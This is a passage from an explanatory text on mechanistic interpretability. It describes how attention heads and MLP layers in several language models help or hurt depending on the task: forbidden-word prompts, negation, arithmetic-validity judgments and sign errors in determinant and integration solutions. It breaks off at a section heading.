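If a head lowers the score of any token it attends to, a prompt that makes it attend to the right answer should cause a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied IOI, found such prompts for Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat in *Forbidden Facts*. They asked the model to complete facts with a single word while avoiding a forbidden word. The heads most responsible for avoiding it tended to lower the score of tokens they attended to. One of these heads, 27.29, attended strongly to "California" even when a different word was forbidden.

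The researchers asked the model which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and told it not to use the irrelevant word "floor". The model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. They then changed "an obedient assistant" in the instructions to "an obedient assistant from California". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer, even though mentioning a word usually makes a model more likely to repeat it.

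The suppressing heads caused much of the error, but not all of it. The researchers tested this by restoring internal values from the run without the added words. Restoring the top suppressing head brought "California" back to first place, with a probability of 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised the probability to 59.9%, and also restoring four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%.

The same two words also broke the 13-billion-parameter version, which answered "Sure thing!". The researchers found no such prompt for the 70-billion-parameter version. This is only weak evidence that the larger model is immune, because they had analysed attention in detail in just the smallest model.

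As with 10.7, the model's own prediction seems to influence where these heads attend. They attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it was not. But the researchers could not fully explain the attention of any of these heads, and some important heads hardly attended to the forbidden word.

### Syllogisms with opposite answers

Suppressing a word in the prompt can help when the right answer is its opposite. Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, gave GPT-2 small short logic problems about statements that are true or false. Head 10.7 had different effects on the three main types:

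| Type | Example | Right answer | Word 10.7 mainly suppresses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Statement P is true. Statement Q matches statement P. Statement Q is" | true | true | harmful |
| Opposite | "Statement P and statement Q are opposites. Statement P is true. Statement Q is" | false | true | helpful |
| Complex | "Statement P is true. Statement Q matches statement P. Statement R is false. Statement Q is" | true | false | helpful |

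Ablating head 10.7 improved the model's performance on simple problems but substantially reduced the right answer's lead on opposite problems. In complex problems, as in simple ones, "true" is the right answer and appears in the prompt. But 10.7 attends more to the irrelevant "false" in complex problems, so it supports the right answer there instead of working against it.

Saraipour and Zhang identify five heads that suppress the truth value on opposite problems (7.3, 8.10, 9.7, 10.7 and 11.10). Several also appear in IOI, where 10.7 and 11.10 are the Negative Name Movers and 7.3 and 8.10 are S-Inhibition heads. The reversal also appeared with other pairs of words, such as "good" and "bad".

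Suppressing "true" is not enough to make the model write "false", because many other words could take its place. Saraipour and Zhang argue that MLP layers turn the suppressed word into its opposite. But in their example, the layer-10 MLP raises both "true" and "false" to the top of the list. It may make both words plausible, while the heads partly determine which one the model writes. The MLP layers must do more than this, since ablating the relevant ones also reduces the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

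The model was also better at turning "true" into "false" than "false" into "true". When the prompt contained "false", it often answered "false" again. A general bias toward "false" could explain some of its apparent success at negation.

The experiments support copy suppression more clearly as an explanation of what head 10.7 writes than of where it attends. If copying by earlier heads directs 10.7's attention, changing those heads should change its queries. Saraipour and Zhang tested this on opposite problems and found no significant effect.

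They also tested four larger models. Heads that mattered for both simple and opposite problems still tended to affect the two in opposite directions, but success on opposite problems depended closely on negative heads only in Pythia 1.4B. Suppression can nevertheless contribute to negation in newer models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined prompts on which negation changes Gemma 3 12B's answer. Replacing five heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without negation shifted the balance back toward the original answer by a normalised 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads.

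### Heads credited with promoting facts

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also appeared to help GPT-2 avoid repeating false statements. In one set of experiments, the prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 usually copies "Indonesian". Earlier researchers found that strengthening the two heads' attention to the false answer made GPT-2 give the true answer more often. They described the heads as promoting factual recall.

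*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 gave the true answer 412 times. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised that number to 5,274. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had no comparable effect.

They then replaced the false statements with true ones, so that the model only had to repeat the answer. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should do no harm here, whereas heads that suppress copying should make the model worse. Multiplying attention by ten did make GPT-2 worse, and it gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Three similar heads in Pythia-6.9B produced a drop of about the same size, and when that model failed to repeat the fact, it mostly wrote "the" or "also".

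Another comparison suggests that the heads contribute little to recalling facts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the right answer. With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the right answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Suppressing the false answer thus removed one candidate, but the right answer still had to come from elsewhere.

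Multiplying attention by ten can produce weights above one, which never occur in normal operation, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the heads' effect than of its usual size. Even so, the reversal between false and true statements is much easier to explain if the heads suppress copying than if they respond to truth.

GPT-2's most influential heads varied in strength between subject areas, but each consistently favoured either the fact or the copied falsehood. In Pythia-6.9B, however, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the fact in some categories of answer and the falsehood in others. Their average effects were close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed them. Campregher and colleagues did not establish whether these heads perform one operation that suits some categories better than others, or do something different in each.

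### One operation with varying value

A fixed operation explains head 10.7's reversals better than a change of function does. The strongest evidence is a calculation from the head's weights, which predicts, without using any prompts, that the head will lower the scores of most words it attends to. The same operation can lower the score of "Mary" in IOI, raise that of "false" on an opposite syllogism, and lower that of a correct fact the model should repeat. It is less clear what determines where the head attends, since the model's current prediction explains only part of it.

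A negative contribution is not enough to identify a head as doing copy suppression. Researchers also have to check whether the head reduces support for a word it attends to. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt, and found "cancellers", heads that reduce support for the right answer. Compared with heads that support the answer, cancellers attend less to the examples' labels and more to the formatting text at the start.

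Even on ordinary text, where head 10.7 is helpful on average, McDougall and colleagues found that it worsened almost as many predictions as it improved. Most heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. The suppressed word is right on nearly every IOI prompt and wrong on nearly every syllogism prompt, so a head whose effect varies from word to word on ordinary text appears consistently harmful in IOI and consistently helpful in the syllogisms.

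## Forbidden words and arithmetic checking: one operation, right and wrong results

Head 10.7 helps or hurts depending on whether the word it suppresses is the right one. An instruction can also change whether a component helps or hurts, even when the question stays the same. If a user asks for the capital of France, a component that pushes the model toward "Paris" helps it answer correctly. If the user adds that the answer must not contain "Paris", the same push leads to a mistake.

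In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the independent researcher Shailesh Rana measured such pushes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The first version, from January 2026, contained errors in its code and analysis. Rana reran every experiment for the November 2026 version.

### Forbidding the natural answer

The revised study uses 2,500 prompts, each with one natural single-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The model received every prompt in two forms. The first asked for exactly one English word, and the second also told the model not to use the natural answer ("beans" in this example) anywhere in its response. Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt in the second form, for a total of 40,000.

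Write P₀ for the probability that the model answers with the natural word when nothing forbids it. The higher P₀ is, the more often the model breaks the rule:

| P₀ | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

In a fitted curve, the odds of a violation are about 16 times higher at P₀ = 1 than at P₀ = 0. The curve describes averages well but single prompts poorly. Even in the top group, the model complies more than half the time.

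For the internal comparison, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model used the forbidden word when always picking the most probable next token. By this rule, 624 prompts were failures and 1,876 were successes. Failures tend to have a high P₀, so the fairest comparison is among prompts with similar values. In the group with the highest P₀, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes and only 0.19 in the 438 failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a prompt can only count as a failure if the forbidden word stays probable.

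### The last layer's push toward the forbidden word

Rana applied direct logit attribution to the forbidden word. These are the averages for the last layer, layer 27, in the top group with the instruction in place:

| | MLP layer | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
| Failures | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |

The MLP layer pushes toward the forbidden word and attention pushes against it, whether or not the model follows the instruction to avoid the word. The sum of their contributions is 3.17 logits higher on prompts where the model disobeys than on prompts where it obeys. The MLP layer's stronger push accounts for 2.77 of those logits, and attention's weaker opposition accounts for the other 0.40. Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical for the two groups of prompts.

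The MLP layer's polarity flips when the instruction is added, but not between successes and failures under the instruction. The layer pushes toward "beans" with and without the instruction, much as some layers of another model always push toward a minus sign. This push supports the right answer without the instruction and opposes it with the instruction, because the instruction changes which answer is right. Under the instruction, the layer pushes against the right answer in both successes and failures, which differ in how strongly it pushes and how much opposition it meets.

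These figures measure only the forbidden word's logit, not its lead over a competing word, so they show a constant push on that word's score but not on the choice between it and another word.

### Where the instruction takes effect

To find out which layers carry the instruction's effect, Rana patched 125 successes and 125 failures, spread evenly over the five ranges of P₀. In each test, Rana ran the prompt with the instruction but replaced the residual stream at the last position after one chosen layer with its value from the run without the instruction.

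The replacement changed almost nothing up to layer 17. In successes, it raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 after layers 24 and 25, 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. The last figure needs no causal interpretation, because only the final readout follows layer 27. Replacing the stream there reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, so 0.38 is the instruction's whole average effect on these prompts. The figures for the earlier layers are more informative. When the model received an uninstructed stream after layer 25, its last two layers still removed most of the word's probability, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier positions in the text.

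In failures, the replacement instead lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15 after layer 24. On these prompts, the instruction had therefore made the forbidden word more likely on average, and the increase was already present several layers before the end. This is not typical of failures, because the patching sample gives each range of P₀ equal weight, whereas 70% of all failures fall in the top range. In that range, the instruction lowers the word's probability on average, but not by enough. Over all 624 failures, the instruction raised the probability in 27.2%, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 39.9% and changed it little in the rest. It also raised the probability in 12.8% of successes.

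The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so the failures cannot be explained by the instruction drawing attention to the word it forbids. The first version of the study had not measured the rate for successes. Attending to the word may even help the model comply, since the suppressing heads in Llama 2 and GPT-2 lower a word's score by attending to it. The attention figures are averages over all heads in a layer, so they could hide a few such heads. Patching a single layer's whole attention output never changed the word's probability by more than 0.10, and Rana did not test heads individually.

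### Questions that contain "not"

Questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" create the same conflict between a familiar answer and a correct one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on such questions. After answering the ordinary question correctly, models repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. As with forbidden words, models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

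The researchers traced three changes that the word "not" causes inside Gemma 3 12B. Heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain". Other heads attend more to the words that name the category, such as "the capital of". Certain MLP neurons favour particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

These neurons resemble the stamp in the invented model. Within a category, they tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was. If Paris is a favourite, that helps when the question rules out Madrid but hurts when it rules out Paris. In one comparison, Gemma changed its answer on 53.2% of negated questions when the original answer was not its usual favourite, but on only 34.2% when it was. Further training on alternative answers from the same category raised the first figure to 94.8% and lowered the second to 18.8%, as we would expect if the training mainly strengthened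 the favourites.

Besides promoting a favourite, the neurons suppress the original answer. When the researchers doubled the change that "not" causes in 256 of them, the original answer's log-probability fell by 8.26 and the alternative's fell by 1.06, so most of the shift came from suppression.

The retrieval heads act in the same direction in successes and failures, but with different strength. When the model goes on to change its answer, the share of head 31.13's attention on tokens such as "Spain" drops from 36.3% in the ordinary question to 8.6%. In failures, it drops from 38.1% to only 17.2%. An experiment on 606 failures suggests that this difference explains little. After the researchers removed what five such heads take from these tokens, the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the neurons' change reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced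 it to 57.6%, so more than half of the repeated answers remained under every correction they tried. They also did not find that these heads retrieve the original answer more strongly in the ordinary versions of the questions that later fail.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, put the blame on attention in the middle and late layers. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether a suitable animal scored higher than "frog". The models chose correctly on 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not", but on only 45% to 58% of those with it. The researchers then switched off attention from a chosen layer onward, by letting the last position attend only to itself and to the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, in Llama-3.1-8B from 50.5% to 67.8%. (They report the best layer for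 each model on the same prompts, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.)

The late heads therefore promote "frog" even when "not" has made it wrong. Accuracy on ordinary prompts had nearly reached its normal level without these heads, so they help only slightly when "frog" is right, but they are clearly harmful when it is wrong. Somewhat earlier heads, around layer 14 in Llama, have the opposite effect. They promote words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppress words for the phrase itself.

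The two negation studies give different explanations for why models fail. In the October study, the correction is too weak or favours the answer that the question excludes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the correction works but a separate shortcut overrides it. These explanations may overlap. If "not" weakens a head that retrieves the original answer too little, that head would look like a shortcut to a researcher who switched it off. Neither study tests whether the two sets of heads are the same.

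It is also unclear how the shortcut fits with the forbidden-word results. Switching off late attention improved the base version of Qwen2.5 on negated prompts, from 57.6% to 65.4%, but Rana found that late attention opposed the forbidden word in the instruction-tuned version. The tasks differ, and Rana measured the direct effect of late attention, whereas switching it off measures the total effect.

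### Checking whether two numbers agree

A component that pushes toward a fixed word does so whether or not the word is right. The component in the next case responds to the input text, but to a property that only sometimes goes with a right answer.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to judge worked solutions to simple problems. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution states a sum and then a final number of apples, and the prompt ends with "The above reasoning is". The model should continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

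In all four models, the researchers found *consistency heads*, which compare the final number with the stated sum. One example is head 12.2 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that processes numbers digit by digit. At each digit of the final number, the head attends strongly to the corresponding digit of the sum if the two match. All sums in the test lie between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ. Other heads attend strongly when the digits differ.

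Nothing in this comparison involves adding 5 and 8. If the model's verdict followed the comparison alone, it would come out as follows:

| Stated sum | Final number | Do they agree? | Verdict from agreement | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 | yes | valid | valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | no | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | no | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | yes | valid | invalid |

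The second and fourth rows contain the same miscalculation. The comparison detects it in the second row only because the final number happens to be right. In the fourth row the mistake carries over into the final number, so the two numbers match and the comparison detects no error. The first and fourth rows show the polarity flip. The numbers match in both rows, so the heads promote "valid" in both, which is right for 13 and wrong for 16.

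The models' accuracy follows this pattern closely. Bertolazzi and colleagues scored solutions in pairs, and counted a pair as correct only if the model rejected the version with an error and accepted the version without one.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final number only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
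| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The specialised maths model has the best scores in the first two columns and the worst in the third. It would seem to check arithmetic almost perfectly if we tested it only on solutions with a single error. The third column matters more in practice, because someone who miscalculates a sum will usually copy the wrong result into the final line.

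### Evidence that the heads control the verdict

Attention patterns alone don't show that a head influences the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with 16 in both places, but gave six consistency heads the attention pattern they have when the sum is 16 and the final number is 13. The model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions. The same intervention worked in the other three models, and needed only two heads in Qwen-2.5-Math. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

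The researchers multiplied the inserted attention by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model, so this result, like the one from amplified attention in GPT-2, is better evidence of the direction of the heads' effect than of its usual size. The consistency heads also sit in the lower and middle layers, and later components turn their comparison into a word. The experiment measures the heads' total effect, including the effect through those later components, so their polarity in the strict sense remains unmeasured.

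The researchers also searched for a circuit for each of the two kinds of error that the models do catch, keeping the connections with the largest estimated effect on the verdict. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 92% of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. The 49 shared connections recovered about 79% of the model's logit difference for errors in the sum and 83% for errors in the final number. A single comparison of the two numbers would produce this overlap, because it would detect a mismatch whichever number was wrong. But the search used only solutions that the model had judged correctly, so, as with the name-copying circuit in GPT-2, the circuits might not reproduce the model's mistakes. The researchers did not run them on solutions with the same error in both places.

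### The right sum arrives too late

All four models could do the arithmetic, giving the right sum every time when the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models fail because they compare the two numbers in their middle layers, before the higher layers finish the addition. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the right sum from the residual stream, on each layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it succeeded only in the higher layers.

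The other models fit this explanation less neatly. Probes found some information about the sum in the middle layers of two of them, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-Math. Phi-3-Mini caught the most errors that appeared in both places, and Qwen-2.5-Math caught the fewest. Having the sum early enough is evidently not sufficient if the comparison doesn't use it.

The researchers then supplied the missing information by taking the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-1.5B from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on solutions with the same error in both places rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly. This probably works because the model, having read "5 + 8 = 1", is about to predict "3", so its late layers at that point contain the right second digit. The intervention adds this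 information at the position of the "6" in the text, early enough for the middle layers to detect a conflict. It is unknown whether the consistency heads detect it, because the researchers did not record what those heads did after the change. Similar interventions gave large improvements in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini, but a smaller one in Llama.

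## Plus and minus signs in mathematics: the same layers write correct and incorrect signs

Consistency heads can only catch a mistake that is already in the text. A November 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues examined how models write such mistakes, using solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They found real counterparts to the invented model's stamp and amplifier, and the same layers wrote both the wrong signs and the right ones.

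### One wrong sign

In the first of two tasks, the model computes the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. The determinant is a single number, which one can build up from the determinants of smaller matrices, with alternating signs:

det(A) = a₁M₁ − a₂M₂ + a₃M₃ − a₄M₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the numbers in the top row, and each M is the determinant of the 3×3 matrix left after deleting the top row and the column containing the corresponding a. In one problem, the top row was −3, −4, −4, −3. Qwen-2.5-72B calculated all four 3×3 determinants correctly but wrote a minus in front of the third term, where the formula has a plus.

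| Term | Correct value | Qwen's value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 345 | 345 |
| Second | −160 | −160 |
| Third | +(−4) × 30 = −120 | −(−4) × 30 = +120 |
| Fourth | +18 | +18 |
| Sum | 83 | 323 |

The second task is integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a minus sign with each use. For example, x²eˣ − 2(xeˣ − eˣ) expands to x²eˣ − 2xeˣ + 2eˣ, and a typical mistake is to write a minus before the last term.

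The same researchers had seen these errors in *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026), an earlier benchmark of ten models. When models fail on small matrices, they mostly make calculation errors, such as losing track of a sign. On larger matrices, they often stop calculating and make up a result. The task can get about as hard as 4×4 matrices before this happens.

### Collecting and replaying the solutions

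Agarwal and colleagues ran their full set of tests on five open models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Each model attempted 1,294 integrals and between 675 and 4,050 determinant problems. Two language-model judges, and a person in unclear cases, picked out the failed solutions whose first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. The researchers then added correct solutions that contain the same kind of sign. This gave 3,253 cases, of which 1,528 were errors and 1,725 were correct.

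For each case, they fed the model its own solution up to the token just before the sign and took all measurements there. The main quantity is the written sign's *lead*, its logit minus the other sign's logit.

They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept 2,253 for testing. Before scoring a model's test cases, they recorded six predictions about it. They scored 29 in total, and 23 held. Four of the six failures came from Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest on the test cases. Most figures below combine both sets of cases, so they are more precise than the test results alone but are not all independent confirmations.

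The replay does not always reproduce the original choice. The models had always written their most probable token, so the written sign should have been ahead in every replay, but it was ahead in only 66 of Gemma's 126 determinant errors in the test batch. This mismatch matters for interpreting one of Gemma's layers.

To find where the models settle on a sign, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which reads the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. They included only cases in which the written sign led by at least 2 logits at the final layer. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. Correct answers followed the same pattern, except for Gemma's answers on determinants.

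Some of the early peaks came from the text rather than from any calculation. In Qwen, the token that closes a bracketed term favours a minus sign by 4.87 logits before any layer has run. That lead disappears in the middle layers, and the sign that Qwen writes moves ahead for good only near the final layers.

### Telling stamps from amplifiers

The researchers used direct logit attribution to measure how far each MLP layer pushes toward the sign that the model wrote. When the model writes a minus, a layer that always favours minus looks the same as one that favours whichever sign is leading, because both push toward minus. When the model writes a plus, the layer that always favours minus has a negative contribution toward the written sign, while the other has a positive one.

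The table gives average contributions toward the sign the model wrote on determinants. A "wrong minus" is a minus the model wrote where a plus was correct.

| Layer | Wrong minus | Right minus | Wrong plus | Right plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 75 | +1.74 | +1.72 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama 79 | +1.13 | +2.76 | +2.99 | +3.38 |
| Gemma 58 | +2.18 | +4.56 | −0.98 | +2.30 |

Qwen's layers 75 and 78 both push toward minus in all four groups, so they are stamps. On simple subtraction problems, layer 78 contributed +5.39 toward a written minus and −1.51 toward a written plus. Llama's layer 79 supports the written sign in all four groups, as an amplifier would.

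If two of Qwen's late layers always push toward minus, support for a plus must come from other parts of the model. Agarwal and colleagues call layer 77 a *rescue layer* because it pushes toward the written sign most strongly when that sign is a plus. They argue that Qwen makes sign errors when nothing counteracts its standing bias toward minus.

Layer 77 evidently supports wrong pluses as well as right ones, so the name "rescue layer" describes only half of its behaviour. On the first batch of 59 determinant errors, 30 of which were wrong pluses, it contributed an average of +1.12 toward the wrong sign the model had written.

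The word "amplifier" also goes a little beyond the evidence. Layer 79 is Llama's last layer, and its own push helps determine which sign the model writes, so even a layer that set the sign independently of earlier layers would agree with the written sign on average. Llama's correct answers do fit the amplifier reading, because the written sign already leads by a median of 5.6 logits three quarters of the way through the network and by 26.0 at the end. A direct test would change the lead that reaches layer 79 and check whether the layer's output changes with it.

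### The same figures, measured toward the right sign

To see polarity flips, we have to measure toward the correct sign instead, which reverses every figure for the errors. The next table shows the same data measured this way, grouped by which sign was correct.

| Layer | Plus is right: correct answers | Plus is right: errors | Minus is right: correct answers | Minus is right: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
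| Qwen 75 | −1.02 | −1.74 | +1.72 | +0.72 |
| Llama 79 | +3.38 | −1.13 | +2.76 | −2.99 |
| Gemma 58 | +2.30 | −2.18 | +4.56 | +0.98 |

When Llama writes a plus, layer 79 pushes toward plus by 3.38 logits if the plus is right and by 2.99 if it is wrong. Measured toward the right sign, its contribution flips from +3.38 to −2.99, although the layer follows the same rule and does nearly the same thing in both cases. The contribution also flips between right and wrong answers when we compare only problems with the same right sign. It goes from +3.38 to −1.13 where plus is right, and from +2.76 to −2.99 where minus is right.

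In those comparisons, Qwen's layer 75 favors minus whether or not Qwen answers correctly, so it supports the right answer when minus is right and opposes it when plus is right. Qwen2.5-7B's last MLP layer similarly keeps pushing toward a forbidden word. Averaging over all problems makes layer 75 appear to flip between supporting and opposing the right answer. Weighted by the number of cases, its contribution toward the right sign is +1.30 on correct answers and −0.50 on errors, because minus was right in 159 of the 188 correct answers but only 104 of the 206 errors.

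Layer 75 pushes toward minus by about 1.7 logits when Qwen writes a minus and by 0.7 to 1.0 logits when Qwen writes a plus, so part of its output varies with the sign Qwen writes.

### Does Gemma's layer 58 change its role?

Gemma's layer 58 is the study's best candidate for a component that behaves differently on right and wrong answers. It supports whichever sign Gemma writes on correct determinants, but on determinant errors it pushes toward minus even when Gemma writes a plus.

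We can split the layer's contribution into a fixed part and a part that follows the written sign. Let m be the layer's contribution toward minus when the written sign is minus, and p its contribution toward plus when the written sign is plus. The fixed contribution toward minus is (m − p)/2, and the part that follows the written sign is (m + p)/2.

| Gemma, layer 58 | Fixed push toward minus | Push that follows the written sign |
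|---|---|---|
| Determinants, errors | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Determinants, correct answers | 1.13 | 3.43 |
| Integrals, errors | 1.40 | 2.06 |
| Integrals, correct answers | 1.01 | 3.89 |

The layer's fixed push is similar in all four groups, but the part that follows the written sign is nearly six times as large on correct determinants as on determinant errors. The layer seems to both add a fixed push and amplify the written sign, and its label depends on which effect is larger.

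Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because Gemma settles the sign early when it gets a determinant right. The lead typically peaks about a fifth of the way through the network, where early layers copy minus signs from the recent text. Layer 58, near the end, would then amplify a sign that was already settled.

Two of the paper's results count against this. On correct integrals, Gemma's lead peaks in the last quarter of the network 94% of the time, yet layer 58 acts as an amplifier. On correct determinants, the early lead usually does not last. Its median falls from +14.3 logits at the early peak to −2.4 halfway through the network, then recovers.

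The imperfect replay may also explain the apparent change of role. Suppose Gemma originally wrote a wrong plus but scores minus higher when it reads the same text again. An amplifier would then support minus, and the researchers would record a push against the written sign, as they would for a stamp. There could be many such cases, since the written sign was not ahead in 60 of the 126 test errors, and the averages for layer 58 include them. Leaving them out would show whether the change of role is real.

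### Why the stamps favour minus

The researchers identified the main layers that write signs, and none of them writes a plus. The researchers suggest that models learn this preference for minus from ordinary mathematical writing, in which negative results carry a minus sign ("−67") but positive ones almost never carry a plus ("+67"). They did not measure how often the two signs appear in training text.

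A comparison with Qwen's base model, the version before instruction tuning, fits this suggestion. On short arithmetic texts, layer 78 contributed +3.44 toward a written minus and −1.23 toward a written plus in the base model, and +4.82 and −1.99 in the tuned model. Layer 75 was not a stamp in the base model, where it contributed +1.50 toward a written plus. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the stamp in layer 78 and created the one in layer 75.

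Wrong minuses also outnumber wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491, which Agarwal and colleagues take as further support. Stamps cannot explain most of this imbalance, because it comes mainly from Phi and Mistral, which have no clean stamp. Qwen made almost equal numbers of both errors on determinants (102 and 104), and Gemma made more wrong pluses than wrong minuses.

### Removing the layers' contributions

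The researchers also tested these layers by ablation, removing the part of a layer's output that distinguishes minus from plus, first from single layers and then from up to five at once. For comparison, they did the same to 40 random sets of five layers. The table gives the average change in the wrong sign's lead on determinant errors in the test batch.

| Model | Strongest single layer | Chosen layers together | Average of random sets |
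|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
| Qwen | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |

The chosen layers clearly matter in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Removing them together reversed the sign in 41 of Llama's 192 errors, compared with an average of 11.5 for random sets of layers. In Mistral, removing them had about the same average effect as removing random layers, and in Phi the random layers mattered more. Attention heads had little influence in any model. In the test batch, removing a single head never changed the average lead by more than about half a logit.

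Agarwal and colleagues conclude that several layers write the sign redundantly, so self-repair masks the effect of removing any one of them. But in Llama, adding the layers' separate effects explains most of the result. On integrals, removing layer 79 lowered the lead by 3.46 and removing layer 78 lowered it by 2.62. These sum to 6.08, close to the 7.09 from removing all five layers together. Qwen provides better evidence of compensation. Its strongest layer had an effect of 0.46 on determinants, so five separate removals could add up to at most 2.30, less than the 2.52 from removing the layers together.

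### An edit that removes minus signs

The researchers next tried to correct the errors. They took the unembedding vector for "−", subtracted the one for "+", adjusted the result for the final normalisation and scaled it to length one. This gives a *sign direction* d. At two late layers in each model, they replaced the layer's output h with

h − α(h · d)d.

With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of the output that separates the two signs. With α = 3, the strongest setting in the main experiment, it reverses and doubles that part. The table shows how many determinant signs changed at this setting.

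| Model | Wrong minuses changed | Wrong pluses changed | Right minuses broken | Right pluses broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

An equally strong push in a random direction changed only one of the 923 wrong minuses in the two tasks, so the effect is specific to the sign direction. But the edit does not work as a correction, because in Llama it broke 131 right minuses and repaired at most 62 errors (nine of the 42 changed minuses were not repairs). The damage would be worse in normal use, where right signs are far more common than wrong ones.

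The edit cannot distinguish right signs from wrong ones, because its direction is the difference between the vectors for two tokens, and a minus is the same token whether or not it belongs there. The layers' outputs do not seem to carry this information either. Replacing the output of Llama's layer 79 on errors with its average output on correct answers reversed 27 of 189 signs, but the correct answers contained a different mix of pluses and minuses. When the researchers averaged only over correct answers with the same written sign, the wrong sign's lead grew by 1.00 instead, and only 8 errors changed.

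The wrong pluses give the best causal evidence for the distinction between stamps and amplifiers. Cancelling a layer's push should help a wrong plus if the layer is a stamp, which pushes toward minus even when the model writes a plus. It should weaken the plus if the layer is an amplifier, which supports whichever sign the model writes. The lead of wrong pluses grew by 2.44 logits in Qwen and 1.62 in Gemma, as expected for stamps, and fell by 8.50 in Llama, as expected for amplifiers.

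By the same reasoning, the edit should also have weakened Llama's correct plus signs, yet none of the 72 changed. Their lead may have been too large for the edit to overcome. Llama's correct answers have a median lead of 26 logits, compared with 7.1 for its errors. But nearly all the correct minus signs became wrong, so this explanation works only if the correct plus signs had larger leads than the correct minus signs or the edit moved them less.

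On integrals, the edit changed more of the incorrect minus signs in every model, including 21 of 26 in Llama and 69 of 91 in Mistral. It also made all 24 of Llama's correct minus signs incorrect, but none of its 46 correct plus signs.

These counts cover only the next sign. The researchers could not score enough complete solutions, because the solutions are long and strong edits often left them without a readable final answer, so we don't know how often a changed sign would have led to the right determinant.

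### Why Phi-4 hardly responds

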